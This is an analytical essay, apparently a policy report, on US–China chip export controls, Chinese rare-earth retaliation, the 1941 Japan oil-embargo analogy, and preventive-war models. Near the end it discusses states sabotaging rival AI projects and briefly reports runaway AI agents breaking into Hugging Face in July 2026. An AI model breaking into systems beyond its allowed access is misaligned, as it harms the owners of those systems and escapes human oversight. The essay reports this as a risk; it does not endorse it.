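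The export licences that China began requiring for rare earths in April 2025 hurt much more. Ford had to close a car plant in Chicago for a week that May because it couldn't get enough magnets. The chip controls didn't provoke this countermeasure, which was China's most effective, though it soon affected the controls.

Timing can also exaggerate how much the chip controls caused China's retaliation. Beijing answered the US affiliates rule with several long, technical regulations on 9 October 2025, the first working day after an eight-day national holiday. Officials had probably drafted most of them earlier and were waiting for an occasion to issue them. The US rule may explain why the regulations came out that week, but China might have adopted many of them anyway. Jacob Feldgoise, an analyst at Georgetown University, thinks China is "systematically identifying and controlling technologies"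 in which its companies play a key role, according to The Straits Times' *China curbs humanoid robot exports over security concerns* (2026).

### Magnets and the H20

American officials long said that they would not bargain over export controls. That became hard to believe in the summer of 2025.

In Geneva on 12 May, the two governments agreed to cut their tariffs for 90 days, and Beijing promised to suspend or remove the other measures it had taken since 2 April. Washington thought this meant that China would export rare earths freely again, but Beijing kept its licensing system and approved exports slowly. Washington then stopped sales to China of chip design software and some jet engine parts.

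Negotiators met in London on 9 June and agreed to undo some of these measures. China would approve rare-earth exports faster, and the United States would lift the restrictions it had just imposed. Chinese customs figures show that magnet exports to the United States rose from 46 tonnes in May to 353 in June. American software companies were selling to China again by early July.

In June, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told senators that Washington was not trading chips for rare earths. In mid-July, Nvidia announced that the government would let it resume sales of its H20 chip. Bessent then said the United States had used the H20 in negotiations in Geneva and London, and Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said it was part of the trade deal covering magnets.

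Another plausible explanation for the reversal is that it was a commercial favour to Nvidia. Jensen Huang had been lobbying for these sales and met Trump a few days before Nvidia's announcement. Calling the decision a bargain with China may have made it sound more respectable. Magnet exports had already begun to recover, so the order of events doesn't show that Beijing demanded the H20. Whatever the reason, two members of the American cabinet had publicly described a chip control as something China could bargain over.

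Beijing soon discouraged Chinese companies from buying the H20, even though access to the chip was supposedly what it had won. Perhaps it never wanted the chip much, or perhaps it wanted proof that Washington would back down, which would have made it more confident about using rare earths as leverage again.

### The affiliates rule, Nexperia and Busan

In autumn 2025, China's commerce ministry called the American affiliates rule "extremely malicious" and promised "necessary measures". The rule would have extended American restrictions to subsidiaries of blacklisted companies. Liu (2025), in *Beijing’s anger at ‘extremely malicious’ US move to ramp up pressure*, reported that it could affect tens of thousands of firms.

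The measures of 9 October closely copied American methods. China added five rare earths to its list of controlled exports and claimed authority over goods made abroad. If Chinese rare earths made up 0.1 percent or more of a foreign product's value, its maker might need a Chinese licence to export it. Beijing would normally refuse licences to companies on its blacklists and to any subsidiary in which they owned at least 50 percent, the same threshold as in the American affiliates rule. It also planned to review applications case by case when the rare earths were for making advanced chips. The next day Trump threatened an extra 100 percent tariff on Chinese goods.

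In the same weeks, the case of Nexperia, a Dutch chipmaker, showed how the affiliates rule could hurt an American ally. Nexperia makes diodes, transistors and other simple chips that carmakers use by the billion. Its Chinese owner, Wingtech, had been on the American blacklist since December 2024, so the new rule would have covered Nexperia too. On 30 September the Dutch government used a 1952 law to give itself the power to block the company's decisions. It said it was worried about how Nexperia's Chinese chief executive was running the business. But court documents showed that American officials had told the Dutch in June that he would probably have to leave for Nexperia to get an exemption from American restrictions.

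Nexperia made most of its chips in Europe but sent about 70 percent of them to China for packaging. On 4 October Beijing stopped exports from Nexperia's Chinese operations. Carmakers had trouble replacing chips that cost a few cents, and Honda cut production in North America. Together, American policy and Chinese retaliation had shut down assembly lines at companies with no part in the dispute. After the truce described below, China began to exempt exports for civilian use, and on 19 November the Dutch government suspended its order on Nexperia.

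Trump and Xi Jinping met in Busan, South Korea, on 30 October and agreed to a one-year truce. Trump lowered some tariffs, and each side put several of its recent measures on hold:

| Measure | Status after Busan | Current end of the pause |
|---|---|---|
| US affiliates rule | Suspended | 10 January 2027 |
| China's controls of October 2025 | Suspended | 10 January 2027 |
| China's ban on gallium, germanium, antimony and superhard materials | Suspended | 27 January 2027 |
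| China's licences for seven rare earths, from April 2025 | Still in force | None |
| China's ban on dual-use exports to the US military | Still in force | None |

The two governments openly treated the first two as a pair. Crowell & Moring's *BIS Extends Suspension Of Affiliates Rule Through January 10, 2027* (2026) describes the American suspension as given in exchange for the Chinese one. Both suspensions were due to lapse in November 2026, and on 9 November the governments extended them by two months. The American notice, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026), gives no reason for the extension.

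Under an unwritten part of the truce, Washington would hold off on new technology restrictions while China kept supplying critical minerals, according to The Business Times' *US chip curbs force Xi Jinping to weigh response before Trump summit* (2026). Neither side thought the other was complying. American officials complained that rare-earth magnets were arriving too slowly. China's commerce ministry counted more than 20 hostile measures by the FCC alone after Busan, according to Global Times' *China firmly opposes US ‘business risk advisory’* (2026).

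The disputes of June and August 2026 took place under this truce. The June blacklist included MP Materials and USA Rare Earth, two companies trying to build an American supply of rare earths. In August, Beijing tightened exports of drone parts to the United States, opened a security investigation into imported printers and copiers, and put six American entities on a countermeasures list. China Daily's *China hits back at US with countermeasures* (2026) reported that Beijing described the package as "overall restrained". The description was fair, since Beijing did not reinstate the mineral controls it had suspended.

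### November 2026

The remote-access rule of 16 November was a much harder test. It could cut off about a third of the computing that Chinese companies use for their most advanced models, and it came out three days before Xi was due to host Trump. Dexter Roberts of the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, told The Business Times that export controls upset Beijing more than almost anything except perhaps Taiwan.

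Two Chinese ministries objected the next day. The commerce ministry said the rule departed from what the two presidents had agreed. It threatened countermeasures "should the US side insist on going its own way", according to Global Times' *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors* (2026). This threat was conditional, whereas in December 2024 Beijing simply announced its ban.

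At the Shenzhen summit on 19 November, Xi said that disagreements the two sides couldn't resolve immediately "should be managed constructively to prevent conflicts from escalating", according to NDTV.

A week later, Beijing could have retaliated simply by letting its ban on gallium, germanium and antimony return. The suspension of the ban was due to end on 27 November, but on 24 November the commerce ministry extended it to 27 January 2027. The Straits Times' *China extends pause on US minerals ban to maintain truce* (2026) reports that this came hours after Trump had helped Huang get his job back at Nvidia.

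In 2024 Beijing responded to a chip rule within a day by banning sales of these minerals, but when it responded to another in 2026, after eight days, it kept selling them. Relations then worsened again. On 25 November Washington announced plans for a 20 percent tariff on Chinese goods. The Business Times' *China rejects US business-risk warning, says curbs hurt firms* reports that the tariff matched what China had already accepted, but that Washington threatened to double it if trade talks collapsed.

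On 30 November, two weeks after the chip rule, China announced that exporters of certain legged robots would need a licence from 29 December. The requirement covers robots that are heavy, fast or able to work in extreme temperatures, as well as joints, software and some designs. The commerce ministry said such robots could do reconnaissance and dispose of bombs, according to Global Times' *China to impose export controls on certain legged robots, related software, technologies* (2026).

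The evidence suggests that China tightened its export controls on advanced robots for reasons other than the chip controls, though retaliation for them remains possible. The Straits Times calls the move tit-for-tat for the American restrictions on robots in July. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution told AP that it is part of a wider set of controls on technologies in which China leads (AP's *What to know as China tightens export controls on advanced robots*). In October, a month before the remote-access rule, China had also proposed export controls on 40 other technologies, 23 of them related to AI (China Money Network's *China Proposes New Export Controls on AI Technology Amid US Trade Truce* (2026)). Most would need only registration.

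The ministry complained about the remote-access rule again on 1 December, in a long list of grievances, but announced no countermeasure. As of 2 December, China hadn't taken any step that it presented as a response to the rule.

### Why Beijing held back

Alicia Garcia Herrero, an economist at the investment bank Natixis, thinks Beijing is protecting its relationship with Trump. She told NDTV that Chinese officials blame the rule on divisions inside his administration. If so, punishing the United States as a whole would help the officials they most want to weaken. Rush Doshi's view that the rule came out of the Huang scandal would also give Beijing a reason to wait, because a rule that came about by accident might not last. Huang's return must have encouraged Chinese officials to hope that it wouldn't.

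A simpler explanation is that Beijing had a great deal of trade to lose. Reviving the mineral controls would probably end the truce and China's tariff relief. Chinese exports in September were over 36 percent higher than a year earlier, according to China Money Network, and AI-related products drove much of the growth.

A third possibility is that the rule hasn't hurt much yet. Existing data centres have until February to get licences, and nobody knows how strictly Washington will enforce the rule. Michael Deng of Bloomberg Economics pointed out that Washington was presenting the rule as closing loopholes, which gave Beijing a way to avoid treating it as a new restriction. But the commerce ministry called it a breach of the presidents' understanding.

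Beijing may also be saving its leverage for something bigger. Each time it cuts off a mineral, foreign buyers spend more on finding another supplier. A two-month extension maintains the threat while giving American companies little time to build up stocks. Bonnie Glaser of the German Marshall Fund, an American think tank, told VOA that the new date roughly matches the end of the tariff deal. The new date is 17 days after the deal ends, so Beijing could let the truce collapse on 10 January and still have time to decide about gallium.

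These explanations are compatible, and the public evidence can't show how much each one mattered. But Beijing also had plenty of trade to lose in December 2024, so something other than potential trade losses must have changed its mind by 2026. In December 2024 the Biden administration had seven weeks left, so Beijing had no relationship with it to protect. By 2026 Beijing also had a truce to lose. This makes it look unlikely that Beijing retaliates in kind on principle, and suggests that its restraint depends on Trump continuing to seem useful.

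The next few months should help show why Beijing has not yet retaliated. Trump and Xi expect to meet again in Miami in December. If Beijing retaliates soon after that meeting, it was probably avoiding a public quarrel before the summits. If it waits until Washington starts refusing licences in February, it was waiting for real damage. If it does nothing even then, it has decided either that the truce is worth more than the rented chips or that the rule has little effect.

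### Does the leverage restrain Washington?

A government that expects retaliation should hold back a new control when

chance of retaliation × cost of retaliation > value of the control

Suppose Washington thinks a new chip rule is worth $10 billion and a Chinese cutoff of magnets would cost it $25 billion. It should issue the rule only if it puts the chance of a cutoff below 40 percent. After October 2025 it might reasonably have guessed 60 percent, for an expected cost of $15 billion. If Beijing's restraint in November 2026 lowered that guess to 20 percent, the expected cost would fall to $5 billion, and the next rule would seem worth issuing. The figures are invented, but Beijing does face the problem that not retaliating protects the truce and may also invite another rule.

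The best evidence that China's leverage works is the suspension of the affiliates rule. Washington said the rule closed a significant loophole, but suspended it about six weeks later and still hasn't brought it back. The end of the ban on chip design software is nearly as strong evidence. The H20 decision is weaker evidence because Nvidia's lobbying may also explain it.

The remote-access rule is the best evidence that China's leverage does not always restrain Washington. Washington issued it during the truce, knowing that a Chinese mineral ban could return within days unless Beijing acted to prevent it. The threat of mineral controls also did not stop the Pentagon's list or the FCC's many restrictions. China's leverage seems to restrain measures that would disrupt thousands of companies at once much more than it restrains narrower ones. Even this may overstate its effect, since American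 exporters also disliked the affiliates rule.

China's leverage over minerals works mainly on the president. Congress can pass the bills on chip tracking and chipmaking tools regardless of what Trump has promised Xi. William Yang of the International Crisis Group, a conflict-prevention organization, told NDTV that Democrats are signalling they will push for stricter chip controls when the new Congress meets in January. Beijing could retaliate by restricting mineral exports, but it would be punishing an administration that might have opposed the law.

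### How long it can last

Trump said in November that in 10 months the United States would have all the rare earths it needs, according to NDTV Profit's *US Chip Curbs Force Xi To Weigh Response Before Trump Summit*. If so, China would lose its strongest leverage in September 2027.

Japan's experience suggests a much longer wait. China held up rare-earth shipments to Japan in 2010 during a dispute over islands, and Japan began paying for mines and refineries elsewhere. More than a decade later, it had cut China's share of its supply from about 90 percent to about 60. The United States is spending more. In 2025 the Pentagon became the largest shareholder in MP Materials and guaranteed it a minimum price. The company plans to open a plant in 2028 that would bring its magnet output to 10,000 tonnes a year. Even if the plant opens on time, Chinese dysprosium and terbium will be harder to replace,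 because few refineries outside China can separate them.

Beijing's blacklist of June 2026 may delay projects meant to free the United States from Chinese supplies. Seth reports that it bars anyone, anywhere, from supplying the ten listed companies with dual-use goods of Chinese origin. If MP Materials or USA Rare Earth needs Chinese equipment to build its plants, China can slow construction, much as American controls on chipmaking tools slow SMIC.

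Minerals should still be easier to replace than chips. Rare earth refining is well understood, and China leads largely because it built a big, cheap industry while other countries closed theirs. Other governments can rebuild that capacity with money, time and some tolerance for pollution. China has spent far more on chips, yet Epoch AI estimates that it would make only about 1 percent of Nvidia's output in 2028 using its own high-bandwidth memory. China's mineral leverage will therefore probably stay strong through 2027 and weaken around the end of the decade, before China can do without foreign chips. Beijing thus has a reason to get what it can for its minerals soon, and Washington has one to delay its most provocative controls until the new refineries are running.

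## How an embargo could lead to war

So far the United States and China have used only licences, tariffs and blacklists in their dispute over chips. People who fear the dispute could lead to war usually point to Japan, which attacked Pearl Harbor in December 1941, about four months after the United States stopped selling it oil.

### Japan's oil, 1940–41

Japan invaded China in 1937 and relied on American metal and fuel to keep fighting there. Record (2009), in *Japan's Decision for War in 1941*, describes how Washington withdrew them in stages:

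| Date | American measure |
|---|---|
| January 1940 | Ends the 1911 trade treaty with Japan |
| July 1940 | Bans exports of high-octane aviation fuel, some lubricants and some grades of steel and scrap iron |
| September 1940 | Bans all scrap iron |
| December 1940 to January 1941 | Adds iron ore, steel, copper, zinc, nickel and other metals |
| 26 July 1941 | Freezes Japanese assets in the United States |
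| August 1941 | Oil shipments have stopped |

President Roosevelt hadn't meant the freeze to stop all trade. Japanese buyers would need an export licence from the State Department and a Treasury permit to spend their frozen dollars. Roosevelt called this a "noose around Japan's neck" that he could tighten now and then. He expected a complete oil cut-off to make Japan attack the Dutch East Indies (now Indonesia), the only other convenient source. But Dean Acheson at the State Department and Henry Morgenthau at the Treasury wanted harsher measures and refused every application. Roosevelt found out in August and let the refusals stand.

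Lehmann (2009), who studied trade between the two countries from 1918 to 1941, thinks the embargo was deliberate and grew out of a much older American policy. Both accounts may be partly right, since officials could have planned for years to use Japan's dependence while the president still hoped to use it gradually. The effect on Japan was the same either way, because the oil shipments stopped.

Japan imported 90 percent of its oil, more than three-quarters of it from the United States. Its stocks would last 18 to 24 months at normal rates, and less in a large war. The head of the planning board told a conference in September that liquid fuel would run out by the following June or July, even with strict limits on civilian use. In November the prime minister, Hideki Tojo, said the armed forces had two years of fuel left. The two estimates differed by more than a year, but under either, the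 navy would eventually lack the fuel to sail.

Japan's navy was also losing ground for a reason that had nothing to do with oil. In July 1940 Congress had voted to enlarge the US fleet by 70 percent. Japanese planners compared the two countries' building programmes and projected their own tonnage as a share of America's:

| Year | Japanese naval tonnage as a share of American |
|---|---|
| 1941 | 70% |
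| 1942 | 65% |
| 1943 | 50% |
| 1944 | 30% |

To get the oil back, Japan would have had to leave its alliance with Germany and Italy and withdraw from both Indochina and China. Its leaders feared that the United States would next ask Japan to give up Manchuria. They set a deadline of the end of November for diplomacy. On 7 December, they attacked Pearl Harbor to keep the American fleet away while Japan seized Malaya, the Philippines and the oilfields of the Dutch East Indies.

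### Whether the embargo caused the attack

Bruce Russett, a political scientist whom Record quotes, thought Japan wouldn't have attacked if not for the embargo on strategic materials. Record mostly agrees, though he calls Japan's aggression in Asia the root cause of the war.

The order of events fits poorly with the view that the American freeze on Japanese assets led Japan to war. On 2 July 1941, more than three weeks before the freeze, Japan's leaders approved a move into southern Indochina as a step towards the rest of South-East Asia. They resolved that Japan "will not be deterred by the possibility of being involved in a war" with Britain and the United States. Washington imposed the freeze in response to the move into Indochina.

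But Japan had already lost its American scrap iron, steel and copper by then, and its leaders could guess that oil might be next. Dale Copeland's *Economic Interdependence and War* (2015) argues that dependence on trade encourages peace while leaders expect the trade to continue, and war once they expect to lose it. Mulder's "blockade-phobia" is a similar idea. On either argument, fear of an embargo can push a government into the expansion that brings the embargo on, so it is very hard to say which came first.

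Scott Sagan, also quoted by Record, rejects the common belief that Japan's leaders were irrational. He describes "a prolonged, agonizing debate between two repugnant alternatives". Acheson had judged an attack by Japan's chance of winning, and assumed that no rational Japanese leader would attack a country with ten times Japan's industry. But Japan's leaders were comparing an attack with giving up their empire.

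The embargo explains the timing of the attack better than it explains Japan's expansion, which had begun in Manchuria in 1931. It is less clear why Japan had to fight the United States at all. Its admirals assumed that Washington would defend the British and Dutch colonies, so they wanted to strike first. That assumption may have been wrong. On 12 August the House of Representatives had kept most of the US Army together by a single vote, and Roosevelt doubted that Congress would go to war over European colonies.

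War that winter wasn't inevitable either. Japan's ambassador in Washington, Kichisaburo Nomura, proposed that Japan withdraw its troops from southern Indochina and the United States resume oil sales, restoring the situation before July. The heads of the US Army and Navy liked the idea because they needed time to prepare, but the US government never agreed to it. The proposal might only have delayed the war, since Japan's navy would have kept falling behind.

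### When a declining state attacks

Wars destroy lives and property, so two governments that agree on who would probably win should both prefer a deal that reflects the likely result. In *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), James Fearon explains why they may still fight. A rising state can promise to be generous later, but once it is stronger nobody can make it keep the promise. The declining state may therefore fight now to avoid having to accept worse peace terms later, even if it doesn't expect to be attacked.

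Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, works out how large the shift in power has to be. Suppose two states are dividing something worth 1 a year, and the winner of a war would keep all of it. Let

- *p* be the declining state's chance of winning now, and *p′* its chance from next year on
- *c* be what a war costs it each year, and *k* what the war costs its rival
- *d* be the weight it puts on the future, so that 1 next year is worth *d* today

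With the costs of war written as fixed yearly amounts, Powell's condition for an attack becomes

(p − c) ÷ (1 − d) > 1 + d(p′ + k) ÷ (1 − d)

The left side is the value of fighting now. The state can expect p − c every year, and dividing by 1 − d adds up all the years. The right side is the best peace its rival can credibly offer, which is everything this year and p′ + k a year afterwards. The rival can't promise more than that, because it would then do better by fighting. With p = 0.6, c = k = 0.1 and d = 0.9:

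war now: (0.6 − 0.1) ÷ 0.1 = 5.0

peace if p′ = 0.3: 1 + 0.9 × 0.4 ÷ 0.1 = 4.6

peace if p′ = 0.4: 1 + 0.9 × 0.5 ÷ 0.1 = 5.5

War becomes unavoidable if the state expects its chance of winning to fall in one year from about 60 percent to below about 34 percent, a loss of about 26 percentage points. It would attack if it expected a drop to 30 percent, but if it expected a drop to only 40 percent, there is a deal that both sides would keep. The same 26-point loss spread evenly over ten years wouldn't make war unavoidable, because the rival could make concessions to the state gradually.

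Peace is worth 5.5 to the declining state only if it gets the best offer available. Fearon assumes that the stronger state will later take as much as it can, leaving the declining state just enough to keep it from fighting, or p′ − c. When p′ = 0.4, peace is then worth only 3.7, and the declining state attacks. A slower decline therefore makes peace possible but doesn't guarantee it.

*Bargaining over power* (Chadefaux 2011) argues that shifts in power never lead to war if the two sides can negotiate over the things that make them powerful. A rising state could hand over some of those things or agree not to build them. In such a deal, China would be better off receiving chips than rented computing power, which Washington could cut off as soon as it felt strong enough.

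Monteiro and Debs (2018) point out in *An Economic Theory of War* that these models predict rising states will wait, yet Germany and Japan were weak, rising states when they went to war. The embargo may partly explain why Japan didn't wait, because it gave Japan a reason to expect decline. China has been rising for decades and has had good reason to wait, but an embargo strong enough to reverse its prospects would remove that reason.

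### Why controls could push either way

Controls can also make war less likely when the state that fears decline imposes them. *Sanctions and Preventive War* (McCormack and Pascoe, 2017) shows that sanctions can make a shift in power more gradual when it would otherwise lead to a preventive war. If the United States feared that China would soon overtake it, slowing China with export controls would be much safer than attacking.

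The condition above shows how this could work and how it could go wrong. Suppose the United States would win a war today with probability 0.6 and China with probability 0.4, with the other numbers unchanged.

| Controls | US chance later | US: war now / best peace | China's chance later | China: war now / best peace | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.3 | 5.0 / 4.6 | 0.7 | 3.0 / 8.2 | The US attacks |
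| Moderate | 0.5 | 5.0 / 6.4 | 0.5 | 3.0 / 6.4 | A peaceful deal is possible |
| Crushing | 0.9 | 5.0 / 10.0 | 0.1 | 3.0 / 2.8 | China attacks |

According to Peace Science Digest's *Sanctions as a Tool for Peace*, McCormack and Pascoe also found that moderate sanctions lower the chance of war, while weak or very destructive ones can raise it.

The chip controls seem far from "crushing". They may have delayed Chinese models by six weeks to four months, and a war over Taiwan would depend much more on ships, missiles and submarines than on which country had the better AI models. The controls are therefore very unlikely to have changed either side's chance of winning by 26 percentage points. For the same reason, they can't have done much to prevent an American attack on China, and there is no sign that the United States was considering one in 2022. Both effects would be far larger if AI came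 to decide who wins wars.

### Sanctions and later fighting

In *Sanctions, Signals, and Militarized Conflict*, Lektzian and Sprecher (2007) tested whether sanctions replace force or lead to it. They found a significantly higher probability of military force after a government imposes sanctions, and democracies were especially likely to enter a military dispute. They argue that democratic leaders commit themselves in public and would lose support if they backed down. But voters also want sanctions that do them no harm, and such sanctions don't convince the other side that the leader is serious.

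The difficulty, as with the historical embargoes, is that governments mostly impose sanctions on countries they are already quarrelling with. Some invented numbers show how misleading this can be. Take 1,000 pairs of countries, 100 of them hostile and 900 calm. A fifth of the hostile pairs will fight, and 1 percent of the calm ones, and sanctions make no difference to either. If governments impose sanctions in 50 of the hostile pairs and 50 of the calm ones:

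with sanctions: (50 × 20% + 50 × 1%) ÷ 100 = 10.5%

without sanctions: (50 × 20% + 850 × 1%) ÷ 900 ≈ 2.1%

The countries under sanctions fight five times as often as the others, although the sanctions caused none of the fighting. Researchers can adjust for past wars and alliances, but they can't observe what leaders privately intend. A government that has already decided on war may well impose sanctions first, while it moves its troops. Di Lonardo and Tyson's *Deterrence and Preventive Sanctions* calls the selection problems in this research an "insurmountable challenge". That may be too pessimistic, but we can't tell from the correlation how much danger a new sanction adds.

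Lektzian and Sprecher's explanation also fits the chip controls poorly. It concerns a leader who makes a public demand, fails to win it with sanctions and then feels obliged to go further. Washington has made no general demand of Beijing that could fail this way. Japan's attack also differs from this pattern, because the target of the sanctions started the war.

### Taiwan and TSMC

If a chip embargo led to war, the war would most likely be over Taiwan. Beijing claims the island and has never ruled out taking it by force, and TSMC makes most of the world's advanced chips there. Some writers call the chip industry Taiwan's "silicon shield", because both China and the United States would suffer if a war stopped production.

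Critics worry that the controls weaken the shield, because China has less to lose from the destruction of Taiwan's chip factories if it is already barred from buying their chips. The controls do have this effect, but the critics probably exaggerate its size. China still gets a great deal from Taiwan, including ordinary chips for phones and cars. TSMC also makes nearly all of the foreign AI chips that Chinese companies own or rent, and by ChinaTalk's April count these chips provided about two-thirds of China's AI compute.

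The trade in AI chips is also small compared with what else China would risk in a war over Taiwan. Even the $35 billion order for Nvidia graphics cards equals about 1 percent of China's yearly exports, and a war could close sea lanes and cut off much of that export trade. If that prospect doesn't deter Beijing, continued access to Nvidia's chips is unlikely to.

More worryingly, Beijing might gain from TSMC's destruction. Nvidia relies on TSMC, while Huawei now gets most of its processor silicon from SMIC in mainland China. If Taiwan's factories stopped, American companies would lose most of their new chips and Huawei would keep most of its own.

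If the factories stopped at the end of 2026, China still wouldn't catch up soon. By then American data centres might hold about 31 million H100-equivalents and Chinese ones about 3 million. Even if Huawei made 1 million a year, slightly more than it makes now, it would need 28 years to close the gap, though the older American chips would wear out long before then. But the stoppage would slow the American advance, and China's leaders might want that delay very badly if they thought the United States was a year or two from an AI that would decide the balance of power.

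If China seized TSMC's factories, it would probably get few chips. In 2022 TSMC's chairman, Mark Liu, told CNN that nobody could control the company by force, because an invasion would make its plants inoperable. The plants need constant supplies of foreign chemicals and spare parts, and they need ASML's engineers to service the lithography machines. The governments that control these supplies would almost certainly cut them off. China would also need high-bandwidth memory, most of which comes from South Korea. China might capture some finished chips, and TSMC's engineers could help SMIC over several years if they stayed and cooperated.

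In this respect, chip factories would be much less valuable to capture than oil wells. The Dutch wrecked many of their wells in the East Indies before the Japanese arrived in 1942, but Japan had restored most of the output by the following year. Unlike Japan with its fuel problem, China couldn't reasonably expect conquest to solve its chip problem.

*Broken Nest*, a 2021 article by Jared McKinney and Peter Harris in a US Army War College journal, suggested that the United States and Taiwan threaten to destroy TSMC's plants if China invaded. The threat might deter a government that wanted the factories, but not one that wanted Taiwan for reasons of history and national pride, which Beijing has given since long before TSMC existed. If Beijing wanted to slow American AI, destroying the plants would help it do so.

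TSMC can also restrain China by giving the United States a reason to defend Taiwan, though that reason will weaken as TSMC and others build more plants in America. But if China is sure the United States will fight, it has the same incentive Japan's admirals had, and might begin by attacking American bases in Japan and Guam. Fearon shows that no peaceful settlement is stable if striking first improves a side's chance of winning by more than the two sides' combined war costs, measured as a share of the value of what is in dispute. If those costs are 10 percent for each side, the limit is 20 percentage points. If China would win 55 percent of the time by striking first and 30 percent if struck first, the difference is 25 points, and each side would be tempted to attack before the other did. Fearon doubts that the advantage of striking first has caused many wars by itself, but it makes other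 disputes harder to settle.

### Threats to sabotage AI projects

A government that fears a rival's AI has options short of war. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) argue that no superpower will accept a large disadvantage in AI, because a rival's superintelligence would threaten a country's survival whether the rival controlled it or lost control of it. Hendrycks runs the Center for AI Safety, Schmidt used to run Google, and Wang ran the data company Scale AI at the time. They conclude that states will disable any project that comes too close to building a superintelligence. They call the result mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM), after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction.

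Sabotage would start with spies and cyberattacks, and bombing data centres would be a last resort. If both sides expected their most ambitious projects to be sabotaged, neither would have much reason to start one. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) argues that this deterrence has an advantage over racing, because it slows both countries down.

Nuclear deterrence works if each side can hit back after an attack, so nobody has to act first. The comparison with MAIM is weak on this point because MAIM relies on what Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025), in *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*, describe as "preventive sabotage". A government has to act before its rival's project succeeds, so it has to know how close the project is. It could easily attack too soon or discover the danger too late.

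MAIM also depends on sabotage remaining possible. *Against racing to AGI* warns that AI projects may become very hard to hack or infiltrate, partly because AI will improve surveillance. Rivals could then only threaten to attack the data centres with missiles, which would be dangerously unstable. Chip controls can protect a lead only if companies also secure their model weights against theft, but that security may block sabotage, the mildest way for a frightened rival to stop them.

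*Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, examines the premises one at a time. The first is that China expects to lose nearly all its power if the United States alone develops superintelligence. Beijing's decision to keep out most of the H200s is evidence against this, because a government that expected to be overpowered within a few years would want every chip it could get. The paper also notes that private companies make many of the key decisions about American AI, which makes it harder for Washington to promise restraint on their behalf.

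*Superintelligence Strategy* recommends both deterrence and measures to keep advanced chips from spreading uncontrolled. But controls that widen the American lead also give China more reason than the United States to resort to sabotage. *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* rejects great powers threatening to attack each other over AI, and proposes mutual restraint, assurance and resilience. Restraint would require inspections that neither government has offered, while each country can become more resilient without the other's consent.

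Accidents could also start a conflict. If runaway AI agents broke into a Chinese laboratory, as they broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, the Chinese government might mistake the break-in for deliberate sabotage and retaliate with sabotage of its own.

### What leaders believe about AI

In *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, Burdette and Demelash ask whether AI that matches or exceeds human abilities could tempt states to go to war to secure its advantages or deny them to a rival. Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark summarizes their answer as yes, if people believe in powerful AI (*Import AI 430*, Clark, 2025).

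Clark argues that leaders need to know what AI might do so that they can prepare, but that advisers who convince them it will transform the balance of power may also convince them to attack. The preventive-war condition has the same implication, because it depends on the chance of winning that a government *expects* to have later. American officials who describe AI as a race for permanent supremacy, perhaps to win support for export controls at home, are also telling Beijing that its future chance of winning is close to zero.

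Nobody knows how soon such AI will arrive or what it will do. RAND's *Riesgos geopolíticos en una carrera hacia la inteligencia artificial general* points out that this uncertainty could make leaders feel they must act before it is too late, or could discourage them from taking a huge risk to prevent something that may not happen. Japan's leaders had no such doubt about their oil, so uncertainty probably makes war less likely than it was in 1941.

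Experts also disagree about when the danger would be greatest. Perry World House and RAND's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), a collection of papers, considers both the ambiguous period before such AI exists and the race itself. In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) want the United States to prepare for whichever course AI takes by making its AI systems more resilient and building defences against AI-enabled weapons. Their plan doesn't depend on winning the race or slowing it. If it worked, each country would have less to fear from coming second, and so less reason to attack.

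### How far China's position resembles Japan's

The biggest difference from 1941 is nuclear weapons. Japan's leaders hoped that the United States would tire of a long war and settle, and they could at least imagine surviving a defeat. China and the United States can each destroy the other's cities within an hour. Suppose China has a 0.4 chance of winning now and expects to have none later, as if American superintelligence were certain. With the earlier war costs of 0.1 for each side, it attacks (3.0 against 1.9). If the risk of nuclear war raises the costs to 0.3 each, it doesn't:

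war now: (0.4 − 0.3) ÷ 0.1 = 1.0

peace: 1 + 0.9 × (0 + 0.3) ÷ 0.1 = 3.7

This protection is incomplete, because a government might persuade itself that a blockade of Taiwan or a cyberattack on a data centre would stay limited, and then find that it couldn't back down.

The chip controls also leak far more than the oil embargo did. Britain and the Netherlands froze Japan's assets alongside the United States, and Japan couldn't smuggle in enough oil to run a navy. Chinese companies still rent and smuggle foreign chips in large numbers. They also make about a third of their AI compute at home, whereas Japan produced a tenth of its oil. China's memory makers are expanding quickly, so Beijing can expect its position to improve if it waits. Leakage and domestic production therefore make war less likely, although people usually count them as failures of the controls.

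Chips, unlike oil, aren't used up, so China would not face a date when everything stops. Losing foreign memory chips or rented computing would delay its new AI models but would not keep its warships in port. Beijing would therefore never have to choose between fighting this year and being unable to fight later. This may matter even more than nuclear weapons in keeping a dispute over chips from becoming a military crisis.

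These differences make a war over today's controls very unlikely. The situation would resemble Japan's much more closely if China could no longer get around the controls, its chipmaking stalled, and both governments came to believe that AI would soon decide wars. The controls' strongest supporters are trying to bring about the first two conditions, and many of them already believe that AI will soon decide wars.

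Roosevelt approved a freeze that he could loosen or tighten, and his officials turned it into a total embargo by refusing licences. The November 2026 rule closely resembles that freeze in one respect, because it also leaves much to the officials who review applications. If they refused nearly all of them, Beijing would face a much harsher policy than the one Washington published, and might reasonably assume the president had ordered it.
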